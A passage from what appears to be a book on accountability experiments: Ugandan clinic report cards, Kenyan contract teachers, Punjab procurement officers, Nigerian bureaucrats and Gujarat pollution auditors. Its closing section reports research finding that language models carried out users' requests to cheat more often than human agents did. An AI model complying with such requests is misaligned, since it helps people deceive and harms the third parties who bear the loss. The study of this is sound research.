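In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) tested the programme at 50 rural clinics in nine districts. They randomly chose 25 to receive it from early 2005 and compared them with the other 25. The table combines results from the follow-up with those in J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*.

| | Clinics without the programme | Difference with the programme |
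|---|---|---|
| **After one year** | | |
| Staff absent | 47% | −13 points |
| Waiting time | 131 minutes | −12 minutes |
| Clinics with a suggestion box | 0% | +32 points |
| Under-five deaths per 1,000 births | 144 | −47 |
| **After four years** | | |
| Outpatient visits per month | 650 | about +100 |
| Births at the clinic per month | 13 | +6 |
| Deaths in the first month per 1,000 births | 27.2 | −12.0 |
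| Under-five deaths per 1,000 children per year | 18.7 | −4.4 |

The one-year figures imply that under-five deaths fell by a third. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues later estimated the fall at 26 per cent, perhaps because they counted deaths per year of child life rather than per birth. Villagers also monitored the clinics more, so each step by which the meetings were meant to improve children's health seemed to be working.

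The effects lasted, although the organisers spent only about ten days in each community over four years. In the follow-up, under-five deaths were 23 per cent lower with the programme and infant deaths were 28 per cent lower. If each of the roughly 2,500 households around a clinic had one young child, and the same reduction applied to all these children, the programme prevented nearly 40 deaths per clinic in three and a half years. It cost about $10,000 per community, or roughly $265 per death prevented, which helps explain why aid organisations took such an interest.

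However, 50 clinics is a small sample for measuring something as rare as a child's death. The follow-up had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 25 per cent, but only a 60 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 20 per cent. A study of this size detects a small effect mainly when chance exaggerates it, so the true reduction may well be less than 23 per cent.

### The same meetings without a report card

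The report cards were the most expensive part of the programme, so Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues also tested it without them. In 2007 they added 25 clinics in the same districts and chose 13 at random for this version. Communities around these 13 held the same kinds of meetings and wrote the same kind of joint plan, but saw no figures on how their clinic was doing.

Two years later, care at these clinics was no better and people did not visit them more often. Fewer households went to traditional healers or treated themselves, and infants weighed slightly more for their age, but the other health measures did not change. A written pact was evidently not enough by itself to improve care, even with five days of meetings to produce it.

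The plans may help explain the difference. Attendance at the meetings and the number of actions agreed were about the same with and without the card. But communities without the card mostly asked for things somebody else had to provide, such as more money from the government. Those with the card wrote almost entirely about things the staff or patients could change themselves, including absences, opening hours and waiting times.

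Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues think the card helped villagers to tell bad work from bad luck. Suppose that half of badly performing clinics have idle staff and the other half have hard-working staff but no supplies. Poor health in the area fits both explanations equally well, so it doesn't show who is to blame. Now suppose the card shows that staff are often absent, which is true of 80 per cent of the clinics with idle staff and 20 per cent of the others. The chance that the staff are idle rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and they can less easily blame the ministry.

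The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers did not design the two trials to be compared, and the clinics without report cards belonged to the one that started two years later. That trial was also so small that it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in child deaths only if the fall was at least 40 per cent, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the follow-up. Even so, the effects on infant deaths and clinic use differed significantly between the two trials.

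### The larger trial

Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tried to reproduce the first programme as closely as possible. Their version, Accountability Can Transform (ACT) Health, started in 2014 in 16 districts. On average, 100 people came to each community meeting, and 50 villagers and four staff members came to the joint meeting to write the pact. The organisers returned every six months to check progress on the promises.

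The study covered 376 health centres, half of which received only parts of the programme. The main comparison is between 92 centres that received all of it and 95 that received none. Researchers interviewed 7,288 households around these 187 centres before the programme and again about 20 months after it began. They also interviewed most of the households in between. The interviewers did not know which centres had the programme.

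The quality of treatment rose by 0.070 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.018 to 0.122), which would move an average household from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Patients' satisfaction rose by 0.077 standard deviations. Patients were 2.3 percentage points more likely to say that someone had clearly explained their diagnosis, and 1.5 points more likely to have had privacy.

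The largest practical gain was in medicines. Centres with the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs in the previous three months. Without this item, the overall gain in quality is not statistically significant. Staff may have sent in their orders on time or stolen less. In the survey, 88 per cent of households named health workers selling drugs on the side as an important reason for poor service.

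People did not use the centres more, their children were not healthier on average, and child mortality did not fall. Raffler and colleagues say they can rule out even very small reductions in mortality. That estimate is surprisingly precise for 187 areas with about 40 surveyed households each, so the finding on deaths may be less certain than the finding on use. But they also followed more than 10,000 children month by month and again found no effect. According to EGAP's *Does Bottom-Up Accountability Work?*, the partial versions of the programme did not increase use or improve health either.

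### Pressure, use and the direct effect on staff

A programme like this could improve health in three ways. Villagers could put pressure on staff (*citizen pressure*), sick people could come to the clinic more often (*utilisation*), or staff could change their behaviour simply because they took part in the programme. Raffler and colleagues measured each separately.

They found no evidence that pressure increased. Only two of their seven measures of monitoring and pressure changed significantly, and both fell. Villagers became less likely to think they would find out if staff made little effort, and staff became less likely to think villagers would notice if they stayed away. Villagers did not feel more able to improve the clinic or more responsible for watching it.

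One possible reason is that the programme reached too few people, since fewer than 20 per cent of households in its villages had heard of the joint meetings or the community discussions. Raffler and colleagues doubt this, because 100 informed people should be enough to monitor a handful of staff. Free riding may have discouraged some of them from monitoring, as it did in the Indonesian road meetings.

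A better explanation is that villagers could do almost nothing to a nurse who ignored them. As with the builder, the prospect of being caught deters nobody if the penalty is tiny, and villagers who realise this have little reason to check. Staff could also plausibly blame shortages on the government, which everyone knew often failed to deliver supplies.

Since neither pressure nor use increased, Raffler and colleagues conclude that the programme affected staff directly. The items that improved most were ones staff could control without more money or colleagues. Hearing that patients rated their centre below the district average might have embarrassed staff, or the report cards and visits might have made them feel watched.

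Local health officials could attend the meetings, and where they did, the effect on the quality of treatment was nearly twice as large. Their presence made no difference to citizen monitoring or pressure. Unlike villagers, these officials had authority over the staff, so the result looks more like top-down monitoring than bottom-up oversight. But Raffler and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. They also did not randomly assign officials to meetings, so the officials who attended may have supervised their clinics better in other ways too.

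The trial cannot separate the possible causes of the direct effect. Staff may have responded to the report card, to having made a promise in public, or to the organisers' return visits, which were a kind of inspection even though the organisers could not punish anyone.

### Does the programme need poor health to work?

Child mortality in Uganda fell a great deal between the two trials. Raffler and colleagues think this is the main reason the results differed, because it may be easier to improve health where it is very poor. Their first evidence comes from their own trial, where the programme significantly reduced child mortality in areas where families had reported child deaths in the first survey. It also increased the use of health centres in areas with above-median child mortality.

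In 2018, Innovations for Poverty Action's *Bottom-Up Monitoring of Healthcare Providers in Uganda* reported no effect on health, on average or in any specific group. A year later, the three researchers wrote in VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* (2019) that mortality had fallen in areas where it had started close to the level in the first trial. They had planned to look at this group before they saw the final data, so the result is better evidence than if they had chosen the group afterwards. But neither use nor the quality of treatment had improved in that group, so it's hard to see how the programme could have saved children's lives.

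Dividing the areas by their recorded deaths is also unreliable, because each survey covered so few families. The households interviewed in one area had roughly 50 young children. Nationally, about 12 in 1,000 young children died each year, so an average area would have had 0.6 deaths in its sample. If every area had faced this risk, about 55 per cent would have recorded no deaths in a year by chance, close to the actual share of about 58 per cent. The areas with recorded deaths may therefore have been almost as healthy as the rest, and if so, it would be odd for the programme to work only there.

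The second piece of evidence is a comparison of similar programmes in other countries. The table below is based on one by Raffler and colleagues. Mortality means deaths before age five per 1,000 births, and a dash means the researchers did not report the outcome.

| Country and starting year | Mortality at the start | More pressure | More use | Better treatment | Fewer child deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
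| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | no | no | no | – |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | no | no | no | – |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | no | no | yes | no |
| Uttar Pradesh (India), 2016 | 78 | – | yes | – | no |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | no | yes | no | yes |

Use increased in the three places with the highest mortality and in none of the others. If three successes were spread at random among six places, they would fall in the three with the highest mortality only one time in 20. This is fairly striking, but Raffler and colleagues originally planned to compare their trial only with the first Ugandan one, and the six places differ in many ways besides mortality. The pattern for deaths is less clear, because they list no effect in Uttar Pradesh in their table but mention one in their introduction.

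The table supports the idea that these programmes save lives by getting more people to use clinics. In Sierra Leone, there were fewer child deaths but no measured increase in citizen pressure or in the quality of treatment. Most of these programmes were run to increase citizen pressure, but only the first Ugandan trial found an increase.

Falling mortality explains some of the difference between the Ugandan trials, because each extra clinic visit saves fewer lives when fewer sick children are in danger of dying. But it doesn't explain why people made no extra visits in the second trial. Visits could still have risen substantially. When the trial began, only 45 per cent of households that needed treatment had gone to a government health centre, while 32 per cent had gone to a traditional healer or treated themselves.

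Staff attendance also had plenty of room to improve. On unannounced visits before the second programme, researchers found only 29 per cent of staff present, compared with about half in the first trial, though the figures may not be strictly comparable because the second trial included smaller centres. Other conditions had improved. For example, 68 per cent of patients now said staff had used some equipment to examine them, up from about 40 per cent. But absence, which the first programme had reduced by more than a quarter, seems to have been at least as bad as before.

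Even if poor health is not the full explanation, the second trial may be a better guide for anyone planning such a programme now. Raffler and colleagues point out that mortality in the typical African country in 2020 was much closer to Uganda's in 2014 than to Uganda's in 2004.

### Other differences between the trials

EGAP suggests that small differences in how the organisers ran the programmes could also explain the results. The second programme's staff visited more often, so they are unlikely to have done too little. However, its meetings were smaller than those in the first programme, where more than 150 people came on each of two afternoons.

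The two programmes may also have differed in tone. The second programme's organisers stressed constructive cooperation and trained their staff to prevent conflict between villagers and health workers. That was reasonable, but it may have made villagers less willing to confront a nurse who was often absent. The first programme also tried to defuse disagreements, using role plays in the joint meetings, so the difference may have been small.

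In the second trial, Raffler and colleagues found that the programme had much the same effect on monitoring where the ruling party was strong as where it was weak. They checked this because complaining about a government clinic might look like opposition to the party, which could have made villagers more cautious. J-PAL reports that the first programme worked less well in communities with several ethnic groups or large differences in income. A different mix of communities could therefore explain the smaller effect in the second trial, though nobody seems to have tested this.

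Perhaps the most interesting difference between the trials is what the report cards covered. The cards in the first trial included staff absence and how staff treated patients. Raffler and colleagues say the cards in the second trial covered villagers' knowledge of their rights, their use of the centre, their opinion of its services and their satisfaction. If Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues are right that the first trial's cards worked by showing which problems were the staff's fault, cards about opinions and use would do this less well than cards about absences. Raffler and colleagues similarly say that their cards could not show whether poor results came from low effort or from a lack of staff and supplies.

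## One teacher contract, two employers: Kenya

Unlike the pact between villagers and clinic staff in Uganda, a fixed-term job contract carries a penalty, because a teacher who does badly can lose the job. In a Kenyan trial, the government ran a scheme of such contracts in some primary schools and a charity ran the same scheme in others. Test scores rose in the charity's schools but apparently not in the government's. The difference is uncertain and appears only after adjusting for the schools' earlier performance. The government's teachers waited longer for their pay. More of them also felt that the teachers' union was fighting for them, which may have led them to expect permanent jobs however well they taught.

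### An earlier trial with one employer

Most Kenyan primary teachers are civil servants with permanent jobs. Trained graduates often wait years for such a job, and parents used to pay some of them to teach in the meantime. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2015), in *School governance, teacher incentives, and pupil–teacher ratios*, studied a charity that revived this practice in western Kenya in 2005 and 2006. It gave 70 schools money to hire one extra teacher each, at about a quarter of a civil servant's pay, on a one-year contract that the school committee could renew. Another 70 schools received nothing. In the schools with an extra teacher, a random draw decided which first-grade pupils the new teacher taught.

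In a randomly chosen half of the 70 schools, the committee also received 90 minutes of training in interviewing candidates, checking attendance and reviewing the teacher's work. The table shows how often observers found teachers in class and how pupils scored after 19 months, in standard deviations relative to the comparison schools. Standard errors are in brackets.

| School | Teacher | Found teaching | Pupils' test scores |
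|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | civil servant | 58% | – |
| Extra teacher | civil servant | 42% | +0.04 (0.10) |
| | contract teacher | 70% | +0.24 (0.11) |
| Extra teacher and trained committee | civil servant | 50% | +0.18 (0.11) |
| | contract teacher | 79% | +0.22 (0.10) |

The contract teachers' pupils learned more than the civil servants' pupils. The civil servants took the chance to work less, and without the training their pupils gained little, even though average class size fell from 82 to 44. The contract may not explain the whole difference, since contract teachers were also younger and stayed with one class all day.

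Parents could refuse to renew a contract teacher but not a civil servant. Even so, the training seems to have increased both groups' teaching by similar amounts, though either increase alone could be due to chance. The gains in test scores were no longer statistically significant a year after the programme ended.

These teachers could also hope for a permanent job. The civil service had hired 47 per cent of them by the year after the programme, and it was more likely to hire those whose pupils had done well.

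### The same terms from a charity and a ministry

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports the later trial, which ran from June 2010 to October 2011 as a pilot for a national programme. The researchers chose 192 crowded schools across all eight provinces. They randomly assigned 64 to get a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, 64 to get one through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, and 64 to get none.

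The teachers in both groups needed the same certificate, taught the same grades and had the same terms. Their contracts were formally with the school, and the school committee judged whether their work was good enough. The ministry or World Vision funded and supervised the scheme.

This comes close to a direct test of what a written specification does by itself. Companies choose their own contracts, but here the text was meant to be the same for both groups, and the employer was assigned at random. If only the written terms mattered, pupils in both groups should have gained equally.

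Bold and colleagues also varied three things at random within each group. A quarter of the posts paid $121 a month and the rest $67. The committee hired and paid the teacher in half the schools, and the ministry or World Vision did so centrally in the rest. Half the committees received training in overseeing the teacher.

### How large was the gap?

| Method | World Vision | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
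| Final scores only | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.11) | 0.03 (0.12) |
| Adjusted for the school's earlier scores | 0.18 (0.09) | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.10) |
| Change within each school | 0.18 (0.09) | −0.02 (0.10) | 0.20 (0.09) |

The figures are effects on combined English and mathematics scores, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.18 would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile.

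The government's schools and World Vision's had similar final scores. But before the trial, the government's schools were already 0.13 standard deviations ahead of the comparison schools, while World Vision's were 0.01 behind. World Vision's schools therefore made more progress, and Bold and colleagues prefer the figures adjusted for starting scores.

Adjusting for the early lead is reasonable if the government's schools were ahead by chance. The researchers assigned the schools by drawing coloured balls from bags, and they found little sign that the test questions worked differently in the two groups. But if the lead came partly from faulty testing, the adjustment makes the government's results look worse than they were.

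The abstract's claim that contracts offered by the government "produced zero impact" is more definite than the evidence allows. With the adjustment for earlier scores, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the government's effect runs from about −0.16 to 0.20, which includes the effect estimated for World Vision. The difference between the two effects is marginally significant by one method and significant by the other.

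### Pay, supervision and recruitment

After the trial, Bold and colleagues interviewed 111 of the contract teachers and looked for differences that might explain the gap. The last column below shows how much higher or lower a school's test-score gain was where each condition held.

| | Government | World Vision | Associated difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay in pay | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | −0.06 (0.03) per month |
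| School had a monitoring visit | 85% | 96% | +0.21 (0.16) |
| Teacher present on a surprise visit | 63% | 73% | +0.10 (0.14) |
| Teacher turnover | 71% | 45% | −0.10 (0.09) |
| Teacher was a friend or relative of a colleague or committee member | 67% | 37% | +0.06 (0.10) |
| Teacher felt the union represented them | 38% | 15% | −0.21 (0.11) |

Recruitment explains little of the difference between the two employers' results. The government's teachers had slightly more education, and more of them had connections at the school, but neither was clearly related to how much pupils learned. World Vision may have attracted more dedicated teachers, but nobody measured this. Bold and colleagues doubt it, because World Vision had never run schools and the teachers' contracts were with the school.

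Vacancies also explain little of the difference between the two employers' results. On average, the government's schools had a contract teacher for 11.6 of the 17 months, and World Vision's had one for 13.0. If learning rose in proportion to the time a school had a contract teacher, this gap would lower an effect of 0.18 only to 0.16.

The evidence on monitoring is weak. The government's schools were less likely to be visited at all, but visits were not reliably linked to test scores, and the difference in teachers' attendance could be due to chance.

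Late pay is a better-supported explanation. If the extra delay of 0.9 months caused the lower gains, it would account for about 0.05 of the 0.16 gap. But remote schools might have both slower payments and slower learning. Late pay also means that the two groups did not have quite the same contract in practice. Teachers employed by the government could rely less on being paid on time, and some may have concluded that the government would not apply other terms as written either.

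### What the union's campaign changed

The Kenya National Union of Teachers (KNUT) opposed contract teaching from the start. It won a court case against the practice, according to *How KNUT got rid of contract teachers* (2012) by Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions. In July 2010, a month after the teachers in the experiment had started work, KNUT agreed to withdraw the case if the government gradually gave the contract teachers permanent jobs.

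In October 2010, before the pilot's results were in, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The union went on strike in September 2011, and within a week the government agreed to give the 18,000 permanent jobs, as VOA's *Kenya Says Deal Reached to End Teachers Strike* (2011) reported. Bold and colleagues tested the pupils the following month.

The deal did not cover the trial's teachers, but those employed by the government could easily have thought it would. Suppose a permanent job is worth 100 to a teacher, and she makes the extra effort to teach well only if she expects to gain more than 10 from it. If good work raises her chance of getting a permanent job from 30 to 60 per cent, it is worth 30 to her, so she makes the effort. Now suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the union will win permanent jobs for everyone. Good work then matters only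 in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, so it is worth 3 and she does not make the effort. In this example, she makes the effort only if she puts the union's chance of success below two thirds.

This would also explain why the hope of a permanent job did no apparent harm in the earlier trial. Those teachers could expect good results to help them get one. The incentive weakens when teachers believe they will get the job regardless of their results.

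Bold and colleagues did not show directly that teachers held this belief. Duflo and colleagues report that, in an early version of the paper, the government's teachers were much more likely to expect automatic promotion. In the published article, Bold and colleagues rely mainly on whether teachers felt the union represented them. They note that the difference in gains between teachers who felt represented and those who did not is about as large as the gap between the two employers. But that difference would explain the whole gap only if all the government's teachers had felt represented and none of World Vision's had. The shares who felt represented differed by 23 percentage points, which would account for only about 0.05 of the gap.

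The better evidence comes from comparing schools the dispute had reached with schools it had not. Among the government's schools, gains were 0.29 (0.16) lower where there had been contact with the union, and 0.26 (0.14) lower where one of the 18,000 national contract teachers also worked. Among World Vision's schools, neither union contact nor the presence of a national contract teacher made a noticeable difference, though both were about as common there. Bold and colleagues therefore attribute roughly half of the gap to the political backlash.

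The union did not contact schools at random, and it may have visited those where teachers were already unhappy. This is less of a worry for the national contract teachers, because the government placed them using enrolment figures from before the trial. However, both estimates are only marginally significant. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that chance could also explain why the dispute seemed to matter more in the government's schools than in World Vision's.

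A referee suggested resentment as another possible explanation. A contract teacher who earns half as much as the civil-service teacher next door may mind the gap more when the government pays them both. She would then work less because she felt unfairly treated, even if she expected nothing from the union. In Hart's experiment, sellers who felt short-changed likewise punished buyers.

### What the comparison cannot separate

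World Vision and the ministry differed in how promptly they paid teachers, as well as in supervision, recruitment and politics. To the extent that the gap is real, the random draw shows that the choice of employer mattered, but not which of these differences was responsible. The evidence is strongest for late pay and the union dispute, but in both cases it is only correlational.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of being run by a government from the effect of being part of a disputed national reform. World Vision was filling only 64 posts, so the union had little reason to fight it. A charity planning 18,000 posts might also have faced a strike, and a ministry filling 64 posts with no larger plan might have done as well as World Vision.

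Some evidence suggests that the ministry could have made the scheme work. Pupils gained 0.53 standard deviations (0.15) in government schools that combined a trained committee, higher pay and central hiring. The version closest to the national programme had the same pay and hiring but no training, and its estimated effect was −0.25 (0.28). However, Bold and colleagues assigned only four schools to each of these versions, and with 16 versions, a few were likely to look very good or very bad by chance.

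To isolate the effect of expectations, researchers would have to keep the employer the same and change only what teachers believe. For example, the ministry could have told a random half of its teachers, truthfully, that the union's deal would not cover them.

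## Authority, monitoring and pay for purchasing officers in Punjab

*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with the government of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, and about 600 officers who buy everyday supplies for public offices. The trial changed how much officers could do without an accountant's approval. Unlike the Kenyan trial, which changed the employer but not the terms of the job, it kept the employer and the purchasing rules the same. Officers with more authority paid 9 per cent less for goods of the same quality, while bonuses for good purchasing had little effect on average. Greater authority saved more money where the local accountant tended to delay approvals, and bonuses lowered prices only where he did not.

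### What the rules require and what an accountant can check

The *Punjab Procurement Rules 2014* set out a procedure for each size of purchase. At the time, 100,000 rupees were worth about $1,000.

| Value in rupees | Usual procedure |
|---|---|
| below 50,000 | no quotations needed |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | at least three quotations |
| 100,000 to 2 million | advertisement on the procurement authority's website |
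| above 2 million | advertisement online and in two national newspapers |

An officer may not split a planned purchase into smaller ones, so he cannot turn an order for 90,000 rupees into two that need no quotations. He must describe the goods in general terms, and if he cannot avoid naming a brand, he must add "or equivalent". In competitive bidding, the contract goes to the lowest bid that meets the published criteria. The office keeps its records for at least five years.

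Every purchase, however small, must also bring value for money, which the rules define as "the best returns for each rupee spent" in quality, timeliness, reliability and several other respects. This is what the government wants, but it is much harder to check than whether the officer followed the procedure. An accountant can count three quotations but can't easily tell whether the officer looked for the cheapest sellers in town or asked three he already knew.

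The accountants worked for the Accountant General's office, which has a branch in each district. They checked the documents for each purchase before releasing the money, which is called *pre-audit*. The rules require the purchasing office to pay a seller within 30 days, but the office could not pay without the accountant's approval. A seller who expected to wait for months might charge more or refuse to deal with the government. Some accountants left many approvals until June, the last month of Pakistan's fiscal year.

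### How to compare the price of two reams of paper

An office that pays less for paper may have found a better deal or bought worse paper. To tell these apart, Bandiera and colleagues focused on 25 kinds of fairly standard goods and had officers record each purchase in an online system, along with the features that affect its price, such as the size, weight and brand of paper.

The prices that ordinary offices paid then show what each feature is usually worth. Suppose a heavy ream usually costs 600 rupees and a light one 540. An officer who pays 540 for heavy paper has saved 10 per cent, which would appear as a lower price for the same variety. If he buys light paper for 540 instead, he has paid the usual price for thinner paper, which would appear as a move towards cheaper varieties.

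This method can correct only for recorded features. Unrecorded features are a smaller problem for paper than they would be for a bridge or an X-ray machine, which is one reason to be careful about applying the results to larger purchases.

### More authority, a bonus or both

The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One group got more authority, one could earn a bonus, one got both and one carried on as before. The trial covered 26 districts between 2014 and 2016. Officers from different groups worked in the same districts and so dealt with the same accountants, which means that differences between the groups cannot come from one group having better accountants.

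Officers given more authority received a cash float of 100,000 rupees that they could spend without the accountant's prior approval. For other purchases, the government fixed a list of the documents an accountant could ask for, so that he could not keep asking for more. It also tried to release these officers' budgets sooner. The officers still had to follow the procurement rules.

For the bonus, a committee ranked officers by the value for money they achieved. The best received two months' salary, and others received one month's or half a month's. Officers offered only the bonus still needed the accountant's approval.

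Authority alone lowered prices by 9 per cent without lowering quality. The bonus alone had a small effect that could be due to chance, and officers with both did not do clearly better than those with authority alone.

Bandiera and colleagues measured accountants' delay by how many approvals in each district came at the very end of the fiscal year. Giving purchasing officers more authority reduced prices more where the accountant delayed more. The bonus reduced prices where the accountant was prompt.

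Savings were larger under slow accountants, which suggests that the delays themselves mattered. If officers had only resented the checks, as agents resented the minimum in the control game, they might have bought more carefully once they felt trusted, whichever accountant they dealt with. However, officers may also have resented slow accountants more than prompt ones.

The government gave officers several things at once, so the 9 per cent is not purely an effect of authority. A shopkeeper may well give a better price to somebody with cash in hand, whoever has the right to decide. But in Punjab the accountant's power seems to have consisted largely in making people wait, so removing the wait also removed that power. A government that already paid its bills on time might gain much less from the same reform.

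The comparison between accountants is also weaker than the one between groups of officers, because the researchers did not assign accountants to districts at random and there were only 26 districts. Late approvals may be the accountant's fault, but they may also result from late budgets or badly prepared paperwork.

### When should the agent have more authority?

In a 2019 version of the paper, Bandiera and colleagues describe a trade-off between authority, which lets officers use what they know about sellers and prices, and rules, which stop them from enriching themselves. But the people who check that officers follow the rules are also agents with interests of their own.

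Their model can be reduced to a small sum. Suppose that the fair price of an order is 100. If the officer controlled the purchase alone, he would overpay by *A*, perhaps because he is careless or because a seller rewards him. If the accountant's demands settled everything, the office would overpay by *M*, perhaps because sellers add a charge for the long wait. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the accountant's share of control. The office then overpays by

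*wM* + (1 − *w*)*A*.

Moving authority to the officer means lowering *w*, which reduces the price if

*M* > *A*,

that is, if the accountant's interests lie further from the government's than the officer's do. With *A* at 10, *M* at 30 and equal control, the office pays 120. If the accountant's share falls to a quarter, it pays 115. Under a better accountant, whose *M* is only 4, the same reform would raise the price from 107 to 108.5.

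The size of *A* alone does not determine whether giving officers more authority saves money. Officers who overpay by 25 still save money if their accountants would add 40. The fall in prices therefore suggests that, on average in these districts, the accountants' control raised prices more than the officers' own overpaying did, but it is not evidence that the officers were honest.

The sum also helps to explain the effect of the bonuses. A bonus gives the officer a reason to reduce *A*, but the price falls only in proportion to his share of the control. Cutting *A* by 5 saves the office 0.5 if a delaying accountant has nine tenths of the control, and 4 if a prompt accountant has two tenths. An officer under a delaying accountant may see how little difference he can make and not look for a better seller.

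The experiment showed no clear sign that officers with both more authority and a bonus did best, although by this reasoning they should have, since they had a reason to save money and the power to do it. Perhaps the officers who used their new authority were already buying about as well as they could, or perhaps the chance of a prize was too small to add much.

### What the accountant has to gain

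If the accountant is an agent, the same questions apply to him as to the builder. An accountant who approves a purchase with a missing receipt may get into trouble if somebody finds out. One who holds up a good purchase for six months probably won't, because the delay hurts the seller and the office instead. Suppose that asking for another document takes effort he values at 1, and that approving without it carries a 5 per cent chance of losing 100. He gains 4 on average by asking, even if the office loses 50 from the delay. He need not be corrupt to do this, though a corrupt accountant could also use delay to extract a payment.

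A government that doesn't trust its purchasing officers can hire accountants to monitor them, but then it has to trust the accountants or find someone to monitor the accountants too. Adding another monitor is worthwhile only if that person has better reasons to do the job well than the people being monitored have to do theirs.

Letting the accountant see the documents only after the office has paid would reduce his power over sellers. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, Bandiera and colleagues argue that the elaborate pre-audits many officials face probably do more harm than good, and that greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards may work better. An auditor who comes later can't hold up the payment, and Olken's audits in Indonesia reduced theft mainly through the threat of a visit. But the Punjab trial did not vary how strictly auditors checked purchases afterwards, so it did not test the recommendation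 for rigorous later audits.

The effects might also change over a longer period than the trial. Bandiera and colleagues point out that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to purchasing jobs, though it might also improve supervision. Taking power away from the accountants could change who wants to be one, possibly for the better, since the job would appeal less to people who hoped to profit from delays.

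### Autonomy and monitoring in the Nigerian civil service

A study of a much larger body of public work found a similar pattern, though its design was weaker. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) covers about 4,700 government projects in Nigeria, most of them construction projects such as roads and buildings (IGC, *Managing bureaucrats*). It combines independent engineers' assessments of how much of each project was complete with a survey of management in the 63 organisations responsible.

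The survey measured autonomy by, for example, whether officials could contribute to decisions and adapt their work to what they learned. It separately measured how much an organisation used incentives and monitoring. The working paper *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* reports that completion rates were 18 per cent higher in organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy, and 14 per cent lower in those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring. These differences matter because 38 per cent of the projects had never started.

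Rasul and Rogger propose two reasons why incentives and monitoring might do harm. First, officials have many tasks, and an incentive for one draws effort away from the rest. A civil engineer whose superiors count the reports he files may spend his days filing reports while a road stays unfinished. Second, superiors often judge performance subjectively, so an official may do better by pleasing his superior than by finishing the road. The superior would then be a poor monitor in the same sense as the accountant who delays.

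Nobody assigned management practices to these Nigerian organisations at random, however. A ministry may monitor its staff closely because its projects keep failing, or leave them alone because the work is going well. Either habit would produce the same correlations even if monitoring did no harm. Late or missing funds might also lead both to unfinished projects and to more supervision. The Nigerian figures therefore support the Punjab result mainly by showing that it is not limited to small purchases, and they are of little use for estimating how much a reform would achieve.

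### Why more factory inspections did little in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat seems at first to support the opposite conclusion, because monitors there did better when they could use their judgement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of factories. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Factories with twice as many inspections complied with the pollution standards only slightly more often.

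This is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the builder's calculation, in which more inspections mean a higher chance of being caught. The problem seems to have been where the extra inspectors went. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. It reserved heavy penalties mostly for extreme polluters, so moderate polluters faced few consequences if caught.

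Suppose a regulator makes 200 visits a year to 100 plants, and 100 of those visits go to ten extreme polluters, ten each. If the regulator adds 200 visits at random, only about 20 of them go to those ten plants. Total inspections double, but the number that can lead to a heavy penalty rises by just a fifth. The regulator visits the other 90 plants almost three times as often as before, but their risk of a heavy penalty hardly rises.

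In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits imposed about half as much cost on a plant as one in the comparison group. The published paper estimates that inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions about how plants and inspectors behave. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

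The inequality from Punjab is consistent with both trials. A factory owner saves money by polluting, so his interests are far from the public's, and it would make little sense to give him more authority. In Gujarat, the plants to inspect could be chosen by the regulator or at random. Random selection is free of private interests and can't be swayed by bribes, but it uses no information about which plants pollute. The regulator's choices did better because they were at least partly informed and apparently targeted the right plants. If the inspectors had used their discretion to spare friends or collect bribes, random visits might have worked better.

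Private auditors, who also had to measure pollution at industrial plants in Gujarat, had worse incentives. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who told the truth could expect to lose the customer. *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by the same four researchers, reports that auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher.

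In a two-year trial, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The government in Punjab had dealt with poor monitors by giving them less power, whereas this trial kept the monitors and changed whom they had to please. Because the trial changed the assignment, pay and checking together, it can't show which change made the auditors honest.

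## Telling a machine what to do: experiments on honesty when people delegate to AI

People who give a task to an AI system can leave the dishonest part unsaid, much as a factory owner in Gujarat who hired his own auditor didn't need to ask for a false reading, because the auditor could guess what would keep the customer. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. Nearly everyone was honest when reporting their own results, but only about one in seven was honest when they could set a machine a broad goal. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also carried out requests to cheat more often than human agents did. The most effective remedy was a sentence, placed directly after the user's request, that prohibited the exact misconduct.

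In most of the earlier cases, the agent might cheat the principal. Here the principal is tempted to cheat, and someone else bears the loss.

### Ten rolls of a die

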